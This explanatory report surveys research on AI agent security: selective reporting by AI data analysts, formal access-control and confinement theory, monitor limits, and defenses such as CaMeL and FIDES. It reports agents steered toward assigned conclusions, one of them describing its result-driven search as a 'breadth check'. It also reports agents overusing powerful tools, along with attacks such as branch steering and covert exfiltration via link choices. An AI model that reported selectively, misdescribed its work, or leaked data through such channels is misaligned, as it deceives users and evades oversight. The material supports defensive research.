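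The groups' results were almost identical in the first round, diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose a final model. When two agents got nearly the same negative estimate, the one with anti-immigration views treated it as evidence, while the one with pro-immigration views attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them.

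A second AI model reviewed the 160 analyses and passed 137. Human experts judged a sample of 40, and a majority of them passed 31. Each analysis cost about $1.68, so anyone who wanted a particular answer could afford to run hundreds.

Newer models may be harder to steer in this way. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration test with the same instructions. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant effects in the expected direction, similar to the earlier results. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. But GPT-6-Luna also found an effect in nearly every empty dataset, so an agent that resists an assigned opinion can still pick the most striking result.

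The same thing happened when GPT-6-Luna was asked for a policy brief in the voice of a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank. The agent estimated the effect of immigration on six measures of support for welfare. All six estimates were negative, and the agent chose one to report because it was "the clearest negative estimate", a result the think tank was unlikely to want. While testing the alternatives, the agent had written in its log that the tests were a "breadth check" and not a search driven by results.

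Telling a model to look for support for a hypothesis affects its conclusions more than telling it the hypothesis is plausible. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran four models on three datasets with instructions that ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to encouraging a search for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the last instruction than with the first, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible made only a modest difference.

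An AI auditor with access to the full record of each run rejected 57% of runs with the most extreme instructions, compared with 23% of runs with neutral ones. But the analyses it approved still shifted with the instructions.

The bias can also enter after the last query. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told agents to choose whichever defensible result was closest to the hypothesis. With Claude Code, this instruction affected the verdict, but the estimates changed little. In 12 of 20 runs, the agent's plan didn't state what would count as support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in a verdict of support. Under ordinary instructions, 9 of 20 plans omitted this criterion, and only 2 of those 9 runs ended in a verdict of support. Checking the agent's queries would not reveal this, because the difference was in how the agent described the numbers.

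### What a wider check would need to know

A per-call check compares one request with a rule, such as whether a customer in economy may change flights or whether a group has at least ten members. It doesn't cover earlier events, such as the customer moving from basic economy to economy a minute ago or someone else asking about 19 of the same 20 people. Developers can instead check the whole sequence of calls or the system's final state, but both need information that many systems don't keep.

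| Case | What a check on the sequence needs | What the final state shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upgrade the cabin, then change flights | The cabin the customer first booked | An ordinary economy reservation, unless the system keeps the original cabin |
| Cancel, then rebook | A link between the old reservation and the new one | One cancelled reservation and one new one |
| Subtract one total from another | The queries of everyone who might share answers | An unchanged database |
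| Report the best of many analyses | Every analysis the agent tried | An unchanged database and one plausible report |

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested checks on sequences of tool calls. They point out that a payment may be dangerous because of where the agent got the payee's name, and a deletion because nobody approved it. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action, and applied them to recorded runs from existing security tests. In GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

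The false alarms came mainly from gaps in the records. Because the records contained no approvals, the rules flagged every risky action, including those that users had asked for. In the banking tasks, where harmless work often involves payments, the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. To do better, the software would have to record who approved what, when each call happened and where each value came from.

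Even a complete record of the calls may leave out facts that matter. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies requests that look proper to the agent but break a company's rules because of something the agent can't see, such as a customer's status or an earlier event. A checker with access to those facts judged 93% of cases correctly. The test favored the checker, since few companies have all the relevant facts in one place.

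The airline's reservation system could easily store each booking's original cabin and refuse flight changes on any booking that began as basic economy. But this would also stop a customer who upgraded months ago and has paid for the right to change flights. The written policy doesn't settle whether that customer should be able to, so someone at the airline has to decide. It is harder to block customers from canceling one trip and booking another to get around the rule, because a customer who does this may simply have new plans.

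Checking the final state can miss violations too. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which the agent offered to cancel a basic economy reservation that didn't qualify and to give the customer a $100 certificate. The conversation ended before the agent did either. The database was therefore correct and the run got full marks, although a real customer would have left with a promise that the airline's rules didn't allow.

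For totals, differential privacy makes the check easier. The system only has to keep a running sum of ε and stop at the limit, rather than work out what each new combination of answers would reveal, but the answers are noisier.

Selective reporting is the hardest of these to check, because each analysis may be sound. Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent many times on random subsets of the data and comparing how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks strong and when it looks weak. In the think-tank case, GPT-6-Luna was 2.4 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result looked strong as when it looked weak. After correction, the finding was weaker but still significant.

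In the simulated trials with no real effect, this correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false findings from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 extra runs per analysis. The correction can also hide real effects. When the researchers added a modest effect to the data, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time, while the corrected test, with 240 extra runs, detected it only half the time.

Miao and colleagues suggest testing whether a reported result is unusual by comparing it with the results of many other plausible analyses of the same data. By this measure, GPT-6-Luna's finding about immigration was not unusual. A result can pass this test even if an agent picked it as its strongest, since many others may be just as strong. The comparison also depends on the choice of other analyses.

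A company can avoid much of this by fixing the question, the data and the comparison before the agent sees any results. That suits a routine decision such as choosing a supplier. But the company gives up the open-ended exploration that many people use these agents for, and it would need to test any surprising pattern again on new data.

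## What can be proved about restricted access

A mathematical proof can cover every possible sequence of tool calls, while a test covers only the calls someone thought to try, so a proof would be a much better reason to trust a short tool list. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have worked out what such proofs can and cannot establish. Their results apply to any program, including an AI agent.

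### Whether a right can spread

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether an algorithm can determine in advance who might gain access to what. They represented a system as an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object, such as "read" or "own".

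A command changes the table in a fixed series of steps, each of which adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. It may first check that certain rights are present. In one of the paper's examples, Sam creates two files, which makes him their owner. As the owner, he then gives Joe the right to run one and read the other.

A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can ever put that right in a cell that lacked it. Owners routinely share files, so almost any useful system fails this test. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting the owner, and anyone else the owner trusts not to pass the right on, before asking whether the remaining subjects could spread it. With agents, an analyst can easily delete too many subjects, because an MCP server may be honest and still become a confused deputy, so it shouldn't count as trusted.

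Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system. They did this by building an access matrix that imitates a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Each subject represents a cell of the tape and owns the subject for the next cell, which keeps the cells in order. A right that the subject holds to itself represents the symbol in its cell. The subject at the machine's current position also holds a right that represents the machine's state.

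For every move the machine can make, the system has a command that changes these rights to match. When the machine reaches a part of the tape it hasn't used before, the command creates another subject. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every system could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians already knew to be impossible.

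Despite this result, a particular system may be safe, and people may be able to prove it. Harrison and colleagues compare the situation to that of programming language grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can still prove that a particular grammar isn't.

### Systems where the question has an answer

Researchers soon looked for restrictions that would make safety decidable.

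| Kind of system | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
| --- | --- |
| Any commands of the form described above | No |
| No command removes a right or destroys anything | No |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, but probably slowly if the commands differ from case to case |
| No command creates a subject or object | Yes, but probably too slowly for large systems |
| Take-grant | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

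The second result comes from a 1978 paper by Harrison and Ruzzo, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. The third is from the 1976 paper, which describes such systems as "not terribly realistic". A command that makes only one change can't both create a file and name its owner. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the 1976 paper's treatment of these systems and corrected the proof.

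Real computers have limited memory, so they can't keep creating subjects forever. This makes safety decidable in principle, but Harrison and colleagues showed that deciding it can still be extremely hard.

According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the take-grant system in 1976, in which an algorithm can quickly determine whether a right can spread from one party to another. The system is a network of subjects and objects connected by rights. A subject with the "take" right over another party can acquire any right that party holds, and a subject with the "grant" right can give the other party any of its own rights. Subjects can also create new objects and give up rights. The algorithm looks for suitable chains of take and grant links, and checking a network ten times as large takes only about ten times as long.

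Take-grant is fast to analyze because it can express few policies. A subject that can grant one of its rights can grant all of them, so take-grant can't represent an administrator who may grant the right to read a table but not the right to delete it.

The safety question, whether an agent can gain rights it wasn't originally given, is trivial when its tool list is fixed. It becomes hard when the agent can install MCP servers, create access tokens or grant database roles, because each of these can give it new rights. Removing such tools makes the system much easier to analyze.

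A safe access matrix doesn't guarantee that data will stay private. Miller and Shapiro criticized earlier analyses for assuming that systems control access only through permissions. When Alice sends Bob a copy of the password file, Bob gains the authority to read its contents, although the matrix records no new right to the file. Harrison and colleagues could represent some indirect access, such as one program reading a file through another, by briefly adding a "read" right and then removing it. This works only if the modeler knows about the indirect route and includes it.

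### Confining a program

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, looked at data instead of rights. He asked how a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential information can stop it from passing that information to the program's owner, and called this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a malfunction, which shows up in the program's wrong answers.

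Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. The table pairs his examples with similar ones involving agents.

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | Example with an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage that another program can read | A file that the program's owner collects later | Access tokens copied into a support ticket |
| A legitimate output | Information encoded in the customer's bill | A secret in the address of a link posted to Slack |
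| A covert channel, not meant for communication at all | The program's effect on the speed of the computer | Response times from a shared prompt cache |

One of his storage examples shows that a program can send data even if it is only allowed to read. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. The confined program can open the file to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0. A second program, run by the confined program's owner, then tries to write to the file. A failed write means 1, and a successful write means 0. With two more files to keep them in step, the programs can exchange any message this way.

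Total isolation, in which the confined program never calls another program, would stop all these leaks. Lampson considered it impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He instead proposed letting the program call only programs that are trusted not to leak or are themselves confined. Slack's link previews broke this rule because nobody had confined the preview service.

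Lampson proposed that the customer should determine the content of legitimate outputs. For example, a seller could publish its prices so that the customer could calculate the bill in advance. A less strict approach is to limit the form of the output. If an agent can answer a ticket only by choosing one of four standard replies, each reply can carry at most two bits of information, however an attacker manipulates the agent. A tool that accepts free text has no comparable limit.

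Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system. Closing the known channels may also mean slowing a program down or adding pointless disk activity to hide its real behavior. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little sacrifice, but closing the covert ones seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance.

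### How slow a leak has to be

A less demanding option is to limit how fast a covert channel can carry data. The US Orange Book, a set of government criteria for secure computer systems, gave designers target figures. It used the term "covert channel" more broadly than Lampson did, to include storage channels.

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Orange Book, classifies rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considers rates below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommends that, where possible, a system be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds.

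At one bit per second, a 128-bit key leaks in about two minutes and a one-megabyte document in about 93 days. The "acceptable" rate therefore protects large files reasonably well but gives almost no protection to the keys and tokens that agents often handle.

The number of actions an agent takes may be a better measure than time of how much information it can leak. In Ayush Paul's demonstration, Claude spelled out private information by choosing links that each stood for a letter of the alphabet. Each choice from 26 links can carry about 4.7 bits, so 28 choices would be enough to leak a 128-bit key. An agent could make that many requests while researching an ordinary question.

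### When one user has no effect on another

Lampson's approach depends on listing the channels. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference, a property that covers every channel in a model without listing any of them. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

Suppose Nora and Omar use the same computer, and Omar must learn nothing about Nora's work. Let w be any sequence of commands from the two of them, and let w′ be the same sequence with all of Nora's commands removed. Nora doesn't interfere with Omar if, for every possible w,

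what Omar sees after w = what Omar sees after w′

Now suppose they save files in a shared folder. Omar can't see or open Nora's files, but no two files in the folder can have the same name. Nora creates a file called "merger". When Omar tries to create a file with that name, he gets an error. If Nora's command is removed, his attempt succeeds. Her command changes the result he sees, so she interferes with him even though he never reads her file. PostgreSQL's duplicate-address errors reveal hidden customers in the same way.

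Giving each user a separate folder fixes this, but the folders may still share a disk. If Nora fills it, Omar can't save anything, and he learns something about her from the failure. Two runs, one where Nora fills the disk and one where she doesn't, are enough to disprove noninterference. Proving it requires showing that the results match for every sequence of commands.

The definition also covers harmful changes. If an agent can't affect any input to a publishing job, it can't use a permitted write, a trigger or a cache to alter the files that the job loads.

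Complete noninterference would make many agents useless, because it would stop customers from seeing the agents' replies. Goguen and Meseguer also allow policies in which two groups may affect each other only through particular commands. A company could require that an agent affect customers only through its reply tool, but this policy wouldn't restrict what the agent puts in a reply.

Their approach also doesn't address how a system confirms who its users are, or what users can infer by combining facts they are allowed to see. Differential privacy limits that kind of inference. Their model includes only the information the system shows each user, so it wouldn't cover Omar hearing about the merger from a colleague.

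Goguen and Meseguer described four stages of work: finding out what an organization needs, expressing it as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. Only the last stage is purely mathematical. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, another set of lecture slides, calls the definition elegant but warns that it may be hard to apply to real systems.

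### What a monitor can enforce

Many agent designs put a monitor between the model and its tools that watches each call and stops the agent before it breaks a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. His analysis covers firewalls and most operating system access controls.

A monitor observes one run of a program, up to the present. It has no information about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce only rules that forbid some bad event. The event must be detectable from the run so far, and nothing that happens later can make the run acceptable again. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, but Harrison and colleagues use "safety" in a different sense.

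In Schneider's example, a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor blocks every message. Ordinary access control is also a safety property, since the bad event is an attempt to use an object without the necessary right.

A monitor can't ensure that something good eventually happens. Schneider gives the example of a seller who must deliver a service after a customer pays. A monitor can block every other action until the seller delivers, but the seller can still do nothing. For the same reason, a monitor can keep an agent from closing a ticket without answering it, but can't make the agent answer.

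Information flow is harder for a monitor to check because it depends on what would have happened in other runs. Suppose an agent reads a secret key and then tells a customer, "Your order has shipped." The message reveals nothing about the key if the agent would have sent it whatever the key was. But if the agent would have written "Your order is on its way" for a key that began with a different digit, the message reveals something about that digit. The monitor can't distinguish these cases from the message alone, because the words are the same in both.

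A monitor can still prevent this leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as blocking all messages once the agent has read the key, but it would then block harmless messages too. Schneider notes that any monitor meant to prevent information flow has to block some harmless behavior as well. In the extreme case, a monitor could prevent every leak by never letting the program run.

The same limit applies to salary totals. A monitor with a complete history could refuse any total that covers all but one of the people in an earlier total. But it couldn't precisely enforce a rule that the answers reveal nothing about Ana's salary, because whether they do depends on what the answers would have been if she had a different salary.

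Other methods can do more than Schneider's monitors. Some analyze a program's code before it runs and can consider all its possible runs together. These methods suit the ordinary software around an agent better than the language model inside it. Basin et al. (2012) describe work by other researchers on monitors that can also suppress actions or insert new ones.

Even a rule that a monitor can enforce depends on an accurate list of events. To block all messages, the monitor has to recognize every way of sending one. Schneider warned that some of these might be "buried deep within the bowels of the target", meaning the program being monitored. A monitor that checked only email would miss messages sent through ticket replies, link previews, images in a chat window and job logs.

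### The seL4 proofs

The strongest evidence that such guarantees are possible for real software comes from the microkernel seL4. A microkernel is the small central part of an operating system that controls memory, messages and running programs. On seL4, a program can use an object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference to the object that also specifies what the program may do with it.

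Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel can keep groups of programs, called partitions, from learning each other's secrets. Their proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C code that make up the kernel, and a computer checked every step. It builds on two earlier proofs:

- The 2009 proof of functional correctness shows that the code behaves as its specification describes.
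- The 2011 proof of integrity shows that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. It also shows that, in a suitable configuration, programs can't gain further authority.

The 2013 proof also covers confidentiality, using a form of noninterference that permits chosen one-way flows of information between partitions. For example, one partition may read a page of another's memory without being able to send anything back through it.

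The proof assumes that every program outside the kernel is malicious once the system has started. The programs may work together, be written with full knowledge of the kernel's code and run any sequence of instructions. An AI agent in one of these partitions could therefore follow every prompt injection it read and still not get around the kernel's limits. The protection would not depend on the model, so nobody would need to estimate how often the agent resists attacks.

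While working on the proof, Murray and colleagues found channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. One arose because the kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. When a partition gives up its capability, the effect therefore depends on whether another partition still has one, which can reveal something about that other partition. The researchers closed this channel by requiring an extra copy of each shared capability where no partition can reach it, so that no partition ever deletes the last one.

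According to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*, the kernel's original scheduler leaked information through its choice of which program to run next, so the researchers replaced it with one that gives partitions turns in a fixed order. They also had to disable all interrupts (signals from devices that need attention) except the timer's, because the kernel didn't keep different partitions' interrupts apart. The guarantee therefore applies only to a system with the new scheduler and the required configuration.

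The confidentiality proof took about 51 person-months, much less than the 25 person-years for functional correctness. A company is unlikely to put that much work into verifying the ordinary software around a customer-service agent, and that software may change every week.

### What the seL4 proofs leave out

The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing. Partitions that share a processor's cache can affect each other's speed, and a partition can run slightly past its turn by making a request to the kernel just before the turn ends. Murray and colleagues suggest remedies, such as clearing the cache between turns, but leave the choice to whoever builds the system because the remedies slow the system down.

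seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists other conditions. The hardware must work correctly, and nobody may have tampered with it. The proofs also assume the correctness of about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on Arm processors, and leave out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved, since they could overwrite the kernel itself. The 2013 proof also assumed a correct compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. On some processors, later work removed that assumption by checking the machine code directly.

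The proof assumes that the project's hardware model includes every channel for information, which the project acknowledges is false. The proof is still valid, but only for the channels in the model. According to the page, proofs about information flow in general "can never be absolute".

The kernel also can't determine whether a permitted action is sensible. Suppose an agent in one partition is allowed to send commands to a database in another. If the agent adds a ticket and this sets off a trigger that deletes a customer's record, every seL4 proof still holds, because the database has changed only its own memory, as its capabilities allow.

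### What a strong guarantee needs

As the seL4 proofs show, a strong guarantee for an agent would have to state a precise property, such as "no call to the ticket tool can change the customers table". It would also have to include a complete model of everything that could respond to the agent's calls, and list what the guarantee excludes, such as timing or faulty hardware.

Suppose a developer models the ticket tool as only adding one row to the tickets table. The developer can then prove that the tool never changes the customers table. But if the real database has a trigger that updates the customer's last contact date in the customers table whenever a ticket is added, the tool does change that table. The proof is logically valid, but its model of the database omits the trigger, so it gives no assurance about the real one.

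A shared cache can invalidate a proof in the same way. A model of Cline's system that left out the cache would have contained no route from the agent's job to the nightly publishing job, and checking the parts it did include more carefully would not have revealed one. Noninterference fails once the model includes the cache.

A guarantee that states what it excludes is much less dangerous than one that leaves something out without saying so. Someone who reads that a guarantee doesn't cover timing knows to measure response times or give each customer a separate prompt cache, but has no reason to look for a problem if the model of the system simply omits the cache.

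Murray and colleagues had some protection against omissions because earlier proofs connected their model to the kernel's code. When the kernel based a visible choice on information missing from the specification, the proof failed at that point because the specification couldn't account for the choice. The researchers then added the missing detail and repaired the earlier proofs, which took about 23 of the 51 person-months. A diagram of a company's databases, webhooks and chat services has no such connection to the software, so an omission can go unnoticed.

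A proof connected to the code can also miss leaks. Murray and colleagues give the example of moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers, which are small stores of data inside the processor. If the kernel neither read nor cleared them, one partition could leave data there for the next, and the proof might still succeed. Someone would have to compare the model with the hardware to find the problem.

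The seL4 guarantee also requires the links between partitions to stay fixed after the system starts, because changing a link can itself send information both ways. A company's systems rarely stay fixed. After each change, such as a new webhook on the tickets table, the company would have to update the model and recheck the proof before relying on it.

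## Agent designs that enforce limits outside the model

In a typical agent, the model that reads a stranger's email also decides which tool to call next. Several newer designs separate these jobs, or have ordinary software check each call. These limits hold even when an attacker controls what the model writes, but they depend on the software having accurate information about what each tool does.

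### A plan written before the agent reads anything

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one such design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that illustrates the method, in which a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe.

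1. A planning model sees the request and the list of tools, but no calendar entries. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, formats the entries and emails the result to John's address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and fetches the calendar.
3. The formatting step needs a language model, so the interpreter gives the entries to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return text.
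4. The interpreter puts that text into the email and sends it. The planning model never reads it.

CaMeL's interpreter also records where each value came from and checks this record against rules before calling a tool. For example, a rule might let the agent email a document only to people who can already read it.

Suppose a stranger's calendar invitation contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox. The quarantined model may obey, but it can't call the email tool, and the program has no line that reads the inbox, so neither model has to resist the attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines this guarantee, called control-flow integrity, to mean that the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions.

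*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover the user's own request, so if a user pastes in text from a malicious website, the planning model treats it as part of the request. CaMeL also can't handle tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted text, such as "read my emails and do what they ask".

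### Attacker-chosen values inside a fixed plan

CaMeL's most important gap is that an attacker can change the values that a fixed plan uses. In the schedule example, an attacker can rewrite the whole email to John by putting text in the calendar. John would then receive a message from a colleague he trusts, perhaps asking him to ignore a security alert, even though the agent made exactly the planned calls. CaMeL's rules can stop some values from reaching some recipients, but a false schedule passes the same rules as a true one when both come from the same calendar.

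Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the user asks an agent to answer an attacker's email. If the agent's plan includes searching the user's mailbox, hidden text in the email could change what the agent searches for. The text could then make the agent include the results in its reply as invisible characters.

Untrusted values can also determine which part of a plan runs. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Because the planner can't see the screen, its plan has to cover everything that might appear there. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. One common branch closes a cookie notice if a web page shows one. In an attack they call branch steering, the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent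 clicked it and went to the attacker's website.

The researchers left out CaMeL's rules about values because they are hard to write for a click. The same click can log a user in or delete data, depending on what is under the pointer. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but designed an attack to get past each check. They expect any defense of this kind to work only some of the time.

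*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) sets a stricter goal, data-flow integrity, which requires the outcome to stay within what the user authorized even when untrusted data selects a branch or fills in an argument. The paper's design checks web requests and MCP calls against the destinations and arguments that the plan allows for the current branch. This works better for a web address that the planner can name in advance than for the body of an email, whose text isn't known until it is written.

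Using several agents doesn't remove the problem. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that delegate work to one another. A tool's result can't create a new request between agents, but it can still determine which of two prepared requests one agent sends to another.

### Labels on data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which labels every piece of data. Each label records whether the source is trusted and who may read the data. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

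Before each tool call, FIDES applies rules to these labels. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. It may send data only to people allowed to read it.

FIDES stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. If labels were added to an ordinary agent without this step, everything the agent decided after reading a stranger's email would count as untrusted, and it would soon become useless. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner chooses one action at a time, so it can react to trusted results as they arrive.

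Sometimes the planner has to know what a variable contains. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. An isolated model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. The planner sees that answer, which gives an attacker one bit of influence over the planner. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into another variable, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. An attacker can still invent a meeting, but can't make the agent do anything else.

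Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful attacks and, for runs without an attack, the percentage of tasks completed in each environment.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
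| FIDES without rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped the attacks, and the variables recovered part of the usefulness lost to the rules. But applying the rules was easier in the test than it would be in a company, because the researchers labeled a field as untrusted if AgentDojo planted an attack there, and a company has no list of where attacks will appear. They also reviewed AgentDojo's scoring by hand and excluded some attacks it had counted as successful. Some of these had changed a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything confidential, much like the false schedule sent to John.

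FIDES tracks direct data flows. It doesn't provide noninterference, which the researchers considered too restrictive, so someone who sees which tools the agent calls may still learn something from the order of the calls.

The rules also don't determine whether a decision is sensible. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It changed the password because one payment was large, without checking what any of the payments were for. FIDES allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced it.

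### A database agent that doesn't read its results

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their design patterns to ten kinds of agent. One answers questions, such as which of two products will sell better, by writing SQL queries and then Python code that analyzes and charts the results. Either the user or the data in the database could be malicious.

One recommended design for an agent that queries a database has the model write the query and the Python analysis code in advance and never read the rows that come back. Instructions hidden in the database then can't reach the model. The drawback is that the agent can't notice when the data doesn't answer the question and try another query. The design also runs the Python code in a sandbox with only the connections it needs.

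Several kinds of harm remain. The person asking can still manipulate the model through the question. The sandbox doesn't stop private data from appearing in a chart or an answer. Data can also reach the model again if the developer lets the model judge whether the answer is good enough.

They consider a sandbox less important for the SQL queries because SQL is more limited than Python and databases have their own access controls. This holds only if the agent connects through a restricted database role, as the flaws in read-only Postgres servers showed.

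Their simplest pattern is stricter. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions, such as a prepared query with a blank for an order number, and doesn't see the result. The agent can run only queries its developer wrote, so it can't answer questions the developer didn't expect.

### Fewer tools, for less time

CaMeL and FIDES limit what untrusted text can do. Three papers from June 2026 deal instead with how much power an agent has at each moment, which also matters when nobody is attacking it.

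Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents with both narrow and powerful tools would choose the narrow ones. They ran eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three narrow and three powerful tools, and any one of the six was enough for the task. The narrow tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a failure whenever a model used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones.

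Six of the models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of unnecessarily powerful tools. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B scored much lower on a test of harmful behavior, but its rate of using these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped less once those tools began to fail. Training aimed specifically at unnecessary power reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%, which is still too high for training to replace a limit in the software.

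Iyer and Babu built such a limit in software that recalculates the agent's tool list at every step. For each tool, a developer declares what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorization it requires. If a user asks the agent to answer an email, the tool for sending email stays hidden until the software has confirmed the recipient.

The software looks for a sequence of tools that leads to the goal with the lowest score:

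score = number of calls + λ × total risk

A low-risk call adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk call adds 1 and a high-risk call adds 4. With λ set to 2, one high-risk call counts as much as nine low-risk ones. The software then shows the agent the next tool in the sequence, unless that tool still lacks authorization.

They tested seven models in 240 attacks each, comparing the new filter with an older one that shows only the tools needed next and ignores risk. Every model made the attacker's high-risk call in 25% of trials with the older filter and in none with the new one. With the new filter, every model still completed all the tasks that needed a high-risk tool.

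The results are identical at 25% because 20 of the test's 80 tasks offered a dangerous shortcut. When an attack was allowed to forge the authorization, the success rate returned to 25%. Some of the test's authorizations are also weak. For example, reading an email counts as approval to delete it. If a company copied this rule, its agent could delete any email it had read, even though the tool list would look well guarded.

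*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) deals with access that an agent keeps after it has finished the work that required it. In the paper's example, a coding agent changes one file and then briefly needs to edit a second. The paper's system, Portico, gives the agent a handle, which is a temporary reference that works only for the second file. Portico cancels the handle when the tests pass. It doesn't rely on the agent's own statement that it has finished, because an attacker could influence that statement.

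He compared Portico with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Portico blocked the agent's later attempts to read the file again, which occurred in ten runs, and all six scripted attempts to write with an old handle. The other version allowed all sixteen attempts. These results confirm that cancellation works as designed, but they don't show how often real agents misuse old access.

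Portico can't make a model forget what it has read. An agent that copies a password into its notes while it has access still has the password after that access ends.

### Where each design gets its information

A tool's description may leave out some of its effects. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described as writing text to a file but also reports each use, including the size of the text, to a remote service. The description would give an agent working on secret code no reason to avoid the tool.

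One proposal is to analyze the tool's code instead of relying on its description. Software traces every path through the code and lists each effect it finds, such as "writes a file" or "sends data over the network". The analysis can't settle every case in advance, because the same tool may write to a harmless file or a critical one. The developer therefore wraps each such action in a small sandbox, which checks the actual file or address when the tool runs. The analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every action.

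The researchers tested a prototype by replaying recorded sessions from three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Only the combination of analysis and sandboxes allowed all three harmless versions and blocked all three harmful ones. A single sandbox around the whole server allowed two harmful versions and blocked a legitimate change to a settings file. The test was very small, and the researchers supplied the policy for each session themselves.

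The code analysis can't follow a call out of the tool's own program into a database, a shell command or a web service, where most of the side effects in the public cases happened. For a ticket tool, it would report a write to the database but not the trigger that the write sets off.

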